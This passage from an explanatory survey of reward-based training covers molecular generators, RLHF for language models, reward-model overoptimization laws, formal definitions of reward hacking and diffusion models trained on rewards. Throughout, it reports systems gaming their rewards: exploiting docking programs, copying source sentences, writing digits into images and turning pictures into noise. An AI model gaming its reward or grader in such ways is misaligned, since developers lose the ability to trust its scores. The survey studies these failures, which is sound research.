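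The argument for a reward is stronger when good examples are scarce or when "good" is a matter of degree. A generator can't learn directly from inactive molecules by imitation, but the classifier learned from tens of thousands of them. For one of their proteins, the enzyme tankyrase-2, Klähn and colleagues had only 27 measured binders, which are very few to imitate, but they could train a predictor on them and use it to steer REINVENT to 10,000 new candidates.

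Another REINVENT test rewarded similarity to the anti-inflammatory drug Celecoxib, after the drug and about 1,800 related molecules had been removed from the prior's training data. The reduced prior would generate Celecoxib about once in 200 million samples, so sampling from it once and filtering would be impractical. The agent found the drug after 400 steps of 128 samples, or about 51,000 in all. The graded score made this possible because it gave partly similar molecules partial scores, and each batch started from somewhat better molecules than the last.

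Celecoxib and a version of it lacking one methyl group each made up about a third of the output. The second molecule was less similar to the target but more probable under the prior. With σ = 15, these two differences nearly cancel, giving augmented log-probabilities of −4.2 and −4.1.

### Docking scores

When a protein has few or no known binders, designers often use docking programs, which fit a molecule into a model of the protein's binding pocket and score the fit. These scores can correlate poorly with measured potency. For 1,014 tankyrase-2 inhibitors, Klähn and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.08 between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. A far slower simulation method reached 0.33.

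In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) trained a generator called Saturn on docking scores alone. With 10,000 calls to the docking program, it roughly matched the best scores of earlier methods, most of which had used 400,000. The top-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy, and they rated badly on QED, a standard measure of how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. Greasy molecules tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly, so Guo and Schwaller dismiss these as not meaningful. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* explains that a long, flexible carbon chain touches more of the protein, which inflates the docking score. Docking scores therefore reward such chains, while the sulphur rule only failed to penalise them.

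Staying close to the prior should limit this, but only if σ is moderate. Thomas, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *Re-evaluating sample efficiency in de novo molecule generation*, examined a benchmark that had ranked REINVENT first among 25 generators. Its organisers had tuned σ for high scores and chosen 500. At that setting, a molecule that scores 0.1 higher than another is favoured even if the prior makes it 10²¹ times less likely. On a task with a predicted activity score, the top ten molecules in four of five runs were far heavier and greasier than the training data, and many repeated the same fragment several times. When Thomas and colleagues added filters for such properties and for diversity, the ranking changed.

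### Molecules that nobody can make

A high-scoring molecule is useless if chemists cannot make it. In *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, Gao and Coley (2020) tested whether generated molecules could be made, using a synthesis planner, a program that works backwards from a molecule to ingredients that chemists can buy. They tested the 100 best molecules for each design goal from each of three methods, one neural and two genetic algorithms. The table gives the share of molecules for which the planner found a route, with the more difficult goals pooled.

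| Starting data | The data itself | Best molecules | Best molecules, synthesis score added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | 68.3% | 30.2% | 80.2% |
| MOSES | 89.8% | 32.7% | 77.2% |

Choosing better training data, the supervised remedy, worked for generators that only imitated that data. Their molecules were about as easy to make as the ones they had learned from. When generators were optimised for predicted properties, the 21-point advantage of the MOSES data shrank to less than 3 points.

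Changing the objective worked much better. Gao and Coley multiplied it by the SA score, a quick formula based on how common a molecule's fragments are and how complex its structure is. On some tasks this lowered the top molecule's main score by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. They consider this loss acceptable because chemists have to make a molecule before they can test it.

Guo and Schwaller included a planner, AiZynthFinder, in the reward. They combined its result with docking, QED and the SA score using the geometric mean, so a very low value on one part lowers the whole reward. After 1,000 scored molecules, the planner could find routes for 82–91% of the distinct molecules with good docking scores, but there were only four to seven of these molecules per run. With docking and the planner alone, runs found 24 to 49 such molecules, but these were less drug-like, and the best ones still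 had extensive carbon rings that probably exploited the docking program.

Guo and Schwaller then removed from the training data every molecule that AiZynthFinder could solve. The prior trained on the remaining data still generated a few solvable molecules by chance, and reward training reinforced these. Depending on the version of the algorithm, 77% or 97% of the molecules that counted as good under the four-part reward had predicted routes. Selecting examples from the dataset could not have supplied a solvable molecule, because none remained. The planner's result is still a proxy, and Guo and Schwaller stress that a predicted route does not guarantee a successful synthesis.

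Using the planner reduces binding strength by an amount that depends on the protein. Klähn and colleagues ran REINVENT for tankyrase-2 and for the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19, using a predictor that they retrained on simulation results after each round. The table gives the median simulated binding energy of the 25 best molecules, in kcal/mol, where more negative means stronger.

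| Protein | No synthesis score | Planner in every round | Planner in the last round only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankyrase-2 | −37 | −40 | −41 |
| Coronavirus protease | −47 | −38 | −33 |

Using the planner apparently did not weaken binding to tankyrase-2. For the protease, it weakened binding by 9 kcal/mol, and using it later made the result worse. The protease has a larger, more flexible pocket, and the predictor ranked molecules for it less accurately. The team also tried a network that was trained to reproduce AiZynthFinder's results with less compute. On tankyrase-2, nearly all the molecules generated with this network received the top synthesis score, but their median binding energy was only −28 kcal/mol.

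### Rewards that allow for uncertainty

A property predictor is least reliable on molecules unlike its training data, and reward training tends to push a generator toward such molecules. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, therefore give zero reward to any molecule that is too unlike a predictor's training data. Their method searches for the strictest similarity thresholds that still allow good molecules. They used it to design inhibitors of EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, with separate predictors for potency, metabolic stability and the ability to cross membranes. Without the thresholds, the predicted properties improved but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR inhibitors. When the thresholds were applied, the method produced molecules with the typical core of such inhibitors,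 as well as an approved drug that the team had removed from the predictors' training data.

A fixed threshold rules out unfamiliar molecules. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, tested less strict alternatives in REINVENT, again for EGFR. They trained one predictor on 800 molecules to serve as the reward and a second on about 36,000 to check the results. Under ordinary reward training, the first predictor overestimated potency by about 0.9 units on a logarithmic scale, roughly a factor of eight. The gap widened during training, and only about half of the apparent hits were also hits according to the second predictor.

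The first remedy adds the predictor's confidence to the reward as another property to maximise. This produced about as many false hits as before. The second keeps the reward unchanged but gives molecules with uncertain predictions less weight in the loss. It raised the share of true hits from 0.5 to 0.75 and nearly doubled their number. True hits here are judged by the larger model's better predictions, not by laboratory measurement.

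Medina and Janet suggest that weighting the loss works better because it does not distort the reward. It also seems to have another effect, because the leftover log Z terms in the augmented likelihood average out only when the weights are equal. Since scores in this version run from 0 to 1, unequal weights push the model towards the molecules with the highest weights. Weighting the loss therefore probably still rewards confidence, though less directly.

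Handling uncertainty in a reward can open a new loophole, as *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) shows. The generator's reward measured stability by comparing a crystal's energy with that of known crystals of the same elements. With no cap, the reward kept growing as a crystal's energy fell below the level set by the known ones, even where very few crystals set that level. The researchers therefore withheld the reward wherever there were too few known crystals for a sound comparison. But crystals in those cases were no longer penalised either, and the generator shifted towards producing them, in the form of crystals of a single element. The researchers fixed this by giving every single-element crystal a set penalty.

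## Language models trained on human comparisons

ROUGE is a formula, and REINVENT's predictor for the dopamine receptor learned from laboratory measurements. Neither kind of reward exists for most of what people ask a chatbot to do. For example, no formula or instrument scores how clearly a reply explains a tenancy contract, but someone who reads two explanations can usually tell which is better. Researchers first trained reward models on human comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games, and in 2019 a team at OpenAI applied the method to large language models.

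### Why people compare texts instead of rating them

Judging a text takes less skill than writing it. A reader can notice that a summary leaves out the main point without being able to write a good summary in the time available. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, expected comparisons to matter most for tasks where good demonstrations take much skill or time. People also compare the model's own outputs, which can contain mistakes that no human-written example would.

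In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10, which seems simpler than asking for comparisons and could in principle provide more information. They abandoned ratings because careful labelers often put texts in the same order but used different parts of the scale. Many ratings also clustered at values such as 7 and 8, so a careless labeler could pass quality checks by always giving one of those. Labelers also adjusted their standards as the model changed during training. On artificial tasks with a known score, comparisons were almost as useful as the exact scores.

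Human comparisons are noisy. When members of the research team each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. They agreed with the hired labelers less than half the time.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs this number. The training data contain only choices, so something has to connect choices to numbers. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the odds of a person choosing answer A over answer B are exp(r_A) to exp(r_B). The probability of choosing A is then

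P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

= 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_A) gives the second line. If A scores 3.2 and B scores 2.2, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Maximum likelihood training on the recorded choices does the rest. The loss on one comparison is

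loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Each vote for A widens the gap between the scores with a gradient of size 0.27, and each vote for B narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73. These effects balance when 73% of labelers choose A, so the disagreement among labelers determines how far apart the scores end up. If every labeler chose A, training would keep widening the gap.

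This is ordinary supervised learning, but the targets are verdicts on texts, and none of the texts has to be good. The generator then trains on the scores with a policy gradient. (Direct preference optimization, a later method, trains the generator on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, and both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. Adding a constant, such as 5, to every score for one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot determine the constant. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. The constant doesn't affect the best generator, because it cancels out of the tilted distribution. Developers often fix an overall zero point for convenience. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted all scores so that human-written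 summaries averaged zero.

The formula also assumes that one score per answer can describe people's preferences. If 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, each pair's scores differ by about 1, so A and C differ by about 2, and the model predicts that 88% will choose A over C. It cannot represent a group in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Summaries that copied the article

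Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a novel, one in a happy tone and the other in vividly descriptive language. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, and the reward model's loss was the four-way version of the formula above. They then used PPO to train the generator on the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

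The style tasks needed little data. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. The team also trained a generator with rewards from a classifier trained to recognise positive product reviews. People preferred the continuations of the generator trained on comparisons 77% of the time, probably because happy passages in novels read differently from positive reviews. The KL penalty was essential, because without it, training on the review classifier produced text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

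Labelers chose summaries by the model trained on 60,000 labels over human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. But the model was mostly copying. It took 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries whole from the source text. Labelers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries.

A sentence copied from an article is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per dataset and found that 29 of the copying model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate. The counts for a supervised model were 19 and 8, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging unrelated facts. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers suspect that some labelers checked for copied sentences because this was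 a quick way to confirm accuracy. The reward model had learned what the labelers chose, which was itself a proxy for a good summary.

In one run, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have led to gibberish, but with both reversed, the model minimised the reward while still writing natural English. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The run shows how much a reward model learns about bad outputs, which a collection of good examples would leave out.

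### Better labels and a comparison with ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues blamed the earlier labels and collected new ones differently. They gathered comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labelers, answered labelers' questions in a chat room, and monitored how often labelers agreed with the researchers. On a sample of two-way comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The final dataset had about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

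People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter generator trained on these comparisons to the human-written ones in 61% of judgments, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the improvement came from length, because reward training made summaries longer and longer summaries cover more. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between reward training and supervised training. After correcting for length, people still preferred the larger reward-trained generator's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

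These figures compare a model that had tens of thousands of extra human judgments with one that did not. The team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of a reward from the value of more and better human data.

ROUGE was a poor predictor of which of these summaries labelers preferred. When both summaries came from supervised models, labelers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the reward-trained generator, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still matched the labelers' choices 62% of the time. In tests of best-of-n sampling, which generates many summaries per post and keeps the one that scores highest, selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality earlier than selecting by reward model, and at a much lower level.

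The reward models had learned to detect details that barely affect ROUGE scores. When researchers swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. Labelers edited some summaries to make them both better and shorter, and the reward model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

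The team trained generators against an earlier reward model with a range of KL penalties, to see how far they could optimize for such a reward before the summaries got worse. With a strong penalty, people liked the summaries better than those produced before this training. As the penalty weakened, the predicted preference kept rising while the real preference fell.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to nearly anything that customers asked of OpenAI's models. They called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and training had three stages:

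1. Supervised training of GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts.
2. Training a reward model with 6 billion parameters on rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts.
3. PPO on the reward model's scores for 31,000 prompts, with the supervised model as the reference for the KL penalty.

Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produced 36 pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the comparisons from a prompt together prevented the overfitting and saved computing time.

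In the best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only to continue web text, so this gap combines the effects of the supervised stage and the reward stage. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model that had only the supervised stage, a comparison that is more informative about the reward. When answers had to rely on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

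Reward training lowered scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team largely fixed this by mixing in maximum likelihood updates on GPT-3's original training text, much as Paulus and colleagues had mixed a supervised loss into their summariser's training.

InstructGPT's results generalised beyond the individual contractors whose preferences it was trained on. Those contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 70%. A second set of contractors, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. However, both sets came from the same suppliers,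 and Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as trained on the preferences of a specific group, without claiming that it represents human values in general.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

Measuring overoptimization properly takes a huge number of human judgments, because each point on the curve needs its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. They used it to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimized a generator against each proxy and scored the outputs with the gold model, which required no further human judgments.

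They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. Two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α is roughly the initial rate of improvement, and β controls how quickly it wears off. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient. For best-of-n, the derivative α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 samples, and returns to its starting value at d = 5. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so the training reward does not show where the peak is.

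The team had chosen the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The same work varied several other things:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β and a higher peak, and the change was smooth enough to predict.
- More comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance.
- A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from the reward than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better. The gold scores of both peaked at about the same KL.
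- The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the start. It had the same effect as stopping earlier.

The last result is somewhat at odds with Korbak and colleagues' view that the penalty is what makes the method work, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization.

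The decline must come from the proxy becoming less accurate as the generator moves away from the texts that the proxy learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so half of the apparent gain is real and the gold score still rises.

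The gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judges, and it came from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so the proxies may have shared some of its errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what the designers want. The copied summaries of 2019 would have looked like a complete success on these curves, because the labelers chose them.

### When a proxy can never be hacked

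*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under a strict definition of safe, it is nearly impossible to find a reward that is simpler than the true aim but still safe to maximise. The paper calls a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies where the first scores higher on the true reward and the second scores higher on the proxy. If no such policies exist, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

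Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. It ties some sets of rooms that the owner ranks differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

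The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but scores 0 on the proxy. One that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, is worth 0.5 to the owner and scores 0.5, so the proxy ranks it higher. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If the policies include every small adjustment of some policy's probabilities, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so the theorem covers the usual case of training one.

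Their second theorem is more encouraging. It shows that for any finite list of policies, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, and stops before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition, to rule out the case where the policies differ along only one dimension. The theorem could apply to a developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model, but constructing the proxy this way requires knowing the true reward.

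Both theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. They make no assumption about which policies training will reach, which is why the first result is so broad. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never produce the pair of policies that makes it hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

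*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. On Gao and colleagues' curves, any decline in the gold score after its peak would prove a proxy hackable in the strict sense, but under the looser definition hacking begins only where the score falls below its starting value. This definition allows guarantees, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for proxies that its method corrects with feedback.

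### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its results on a benchmark before they spend money on training with it. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with good and bad answers, and it measures how often a reward model scores the good answer highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Most prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. One group of questions has several right answers each. For example, if the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, red and green are both right, and a reward model should score both well above any wrong answer without strongly preferring either.

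The best of more than 100 reward models scored 84.1% overall. It had 8 billion parameters and outscored much larger general-purpose models used as judges. It scored 66.3% on instructions with a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter u.

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation, as did *RM-Bench* (2024) for code and mathematics. The scores are much less reliable for predicting the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found their newer benchmark helpful for PPO, but training could go considerably worse if the reward model and the generator came from different model families. The reward model with the highest benchmark score may therefore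 be the wrong choice for training.

Part of the reason is probably that best-of-n only selects among texts the original generator already produces. Training changes the generator, which then writes texts that a benchmark's fixed answers cannot include.

### Reward models that reason first

Many newer reward models are language models that write an analysis before giving a verdict. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes one, RM-R1, that first works out criteria for the question and then judges the answers against them. Developers typically train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct verdicts. A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) added a reward for sound reasoning. This improved two models by more than 7% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments. Models rewarded only for their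 reasoning gave verdicts that contradicted their own analysis.

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether judges that reason make better rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), generators trained on non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. Those trained on reasoning judges kept improving according to a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which suggests they had found an effective strategy. The gold judge is also a language model, so the strategy could have been better writing or a trick that worked on both judges.

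Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the opposite for creative writing. Their gold judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on pairs of stories that Reddit users had voted on. They used its labels on further pairs to train smaller judges, some that reasoned before answering and some that answered immediately. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set. But when the team trained generators on the smaller judges' verdicts, the judges that answered immediately gave better results in seven of eight matched settings.

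With judges and generators of 4 billion parameters, the generator trained on the immediate judge reached a gold rating of 961. (Ratings are Elo scores fitted with the same Bradley–Terry model.) The one trained on the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a generator trained on an ordinary model that reasoned but had no training as a judge. Training a reasoning judge further could also make it more accurate on the test set but less useful as a reward.

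The two kinds of judge in this experiment differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned. The choice of gold judge may have affected the results even more. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answers immediately, while the other study's, gpt-oss-120b, reasons first. In each study, the winning reward came from the same kind of judge as the gold judge. A follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different judge was inconclusive. Neither study establishes which kind of reward produces text that people prefer.

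### Ensembles, fresh labels and more data

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for instance from different random starting points. The reward can be their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. A text that exploits a quirk of one model then gains little unless the others share that quirk. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites several studies in which ensembles or similarly cautious scores reduced overoptimization. In one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. If all the reward models learned from comparisons in which longer answers always won, they would all reward length.

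Fresh labels deal with such errors more directly, because people judge the texts the generator now produces. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on summarization with 60,000 labels per model. One model's labels were continually updated during training, while another's all concerned the original generator's outputs. Labelers preferred the first model's summaries about 65% of the time. The two methods tied on the style tasks. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, should add βd log k to the final gold score. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 1.4. They did not test this, and the formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first.

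The labels have to be new, not just the texts. Raychev and colleagues sampled new pairs of stories throughout training but never updated the judge that compared them, and the generator trained on the reasoning judge still got worse. They found that larger judges helped, even judges larger than the generator, which fits Gao and colleagues' results on reward-model size.

The gain from collecting more comparisons grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K. This limit grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the reference model brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would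 increase it by about 40%.

Tests of the prediction over that range used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The square-root-of-log curve fitted well (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noise-free labels), and much better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples from a fixed generator. A generator in training can produce texts unlike any of those samples, and the limit on its gains could be lower.

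## Image generators trained on file size, beauty and prompt match

Text-to-image generators learn from pictures with captions, so prompts work only for things that captions tend to mention. Captions rarely mention file size, so prompting for a small file doesn't work. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) chose file size as a test case for that reason in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. A program can measure the file size of any picture by saving it. All their pictures were 512 by 512 pixels, so the size depended only on how well the JPEG format could compress them.

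### Denoising as a chain of decisions

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, over 50 steps in these experiments. A policy gradient requires the log-probability of the model's output, but nobody can compute this exactly for a finished image, because that would mean summing over the countless sequences of partly denoised images that lead to it.

The team's method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each step as a separate decision. The network predicts a mean μ for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the sampler draws that picture from a normal (Gaussian) distribution around μ with a fixed variance σ². The log-probability of one step is then exact and easy to compute:

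log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Here xₜ is the picture with t steps still to go. The reward r arrives only at the end, for the finished picture x₀, and it multiplies the gradients of all the steps:

∇J = average of r(x₀) Σ ∇log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt)

Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0.40 for one pixel and the sampler draws 0.43. Training moves the predicted mean towards 0.43 if the finished picture scores above average for its prompt, and away from 0.43 if it scores below average. Every step gets the same reward whether or not it mattered, just as every token does in basic GRPO.

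### What each reward did to the pictures

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public text-to-image model. For the file-size rewards, each prompt named one of 398 animals. The model removed backgrounds and smoothed the animals when rewarded for small files, and added fine noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses badly, when rewarded for large ones.

The next reward, for beauty, came from the LAION aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated pictures in its data were mostly artworks. When trained with this reward on prompts naming 45 common animals, the image generator shifted from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. The higher scores carried over well to 38 animals not in the training prompts, and less well to everyday objects such as toasters.

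The aesthetic score alone doesn't show what the model lost. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same kind of score. They also measured two things the reward left out, which were how much the pictures differed from each other and how they scored on ImageReward, a model of human preference that takes account of the prompt. They compared DDPO with DRaFT, which backpropagates through the reward, and with two versions of their own method, DAV.

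| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score by 1.4 points but reduced diversity by about a quarter, even though these results come from the last checkpoint saved before the model visibly overoptimized. The fall in ImageReward is less certain, because DDPO's standard deviation on that measure was 1.01.

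During training, DAV draws several candidates at each denoising step and favours those likely to lead to a high reward. It then trains the model to imitate the results by maximum likelihood. This search adds computation to every round of training. A KL penalty preserved more diversity but lowered the aesthetic score by about a point.

### Prompt match and the dolphin on a bike

No simple program can check whether a picture matches its prompt. Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input), to describe each picture in a sentence. The reward was how close this description was in meaning to the prompt, as measured automatically by BERTScore. This needed no new human labels. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

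The pictures came to match their prompts much better. They also became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not explicitly include style. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened either because pictures of animals doing human things are usually cartoons in the original training data, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. The change in style would be a way of exploiting the grader only if the second explanation is right.

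Some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", had no successes before reward training. The team argues that training on that prompt alone would probably never have worked, because there would have been no reward signal. Results for the dolphin prompt improved because all the prompts share one network, so what the network learned from easier prompts also changed its pictures of dolphins. The model also improved on activities outside the training set, such as taking an exam. A reward can therefore teach a model to produce something it never produces at first, if related prompts sometimes succeed.

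### Noise and misspelled turtles

If training for large files continues long enough, the animals disappear and only noise remains. Noise is very hard to compress, so it maximises the reward. The designers wanted a picture of an animal that was also hard to compress, but the reward measured only file size.

Training on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals showed that LLaVA could mistake writing in a picture for the thing the writing described. The generator began to write the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

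DDPO had no way to prevent either problem, so Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of each model and chose the last one before the pictures got worse. They cited Gao and colleagues' finding on language models that a KL penalty may have no more effect than stopping training early. Choosing by eye takes little effort for pictures of animals, but it works only if the deterioration is visible and someone recognises it.

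### Malformed objects under every reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, examined what several popular rewards do to one generator. They used Janus-Pro, which writes a picture as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes text. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of these rewards:

- HPS, a model of human preference that responds strongly to visual appeal.
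- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.
- HPS and GDino together.

Each reward mostly improved the scores closest to it. Training on GDino or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered the measures of preference, beauty and image quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered both measures of prompt match, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains. Three other scores, including PickScore (another model of human preference), did not rise consistently under any reward.

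The pictures fit these results. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colours, even when GDino was added. GDino and ORM led to plain scenes with the named object in the middle. Under every reward, many pictures contained malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and a human body with a bear's head.

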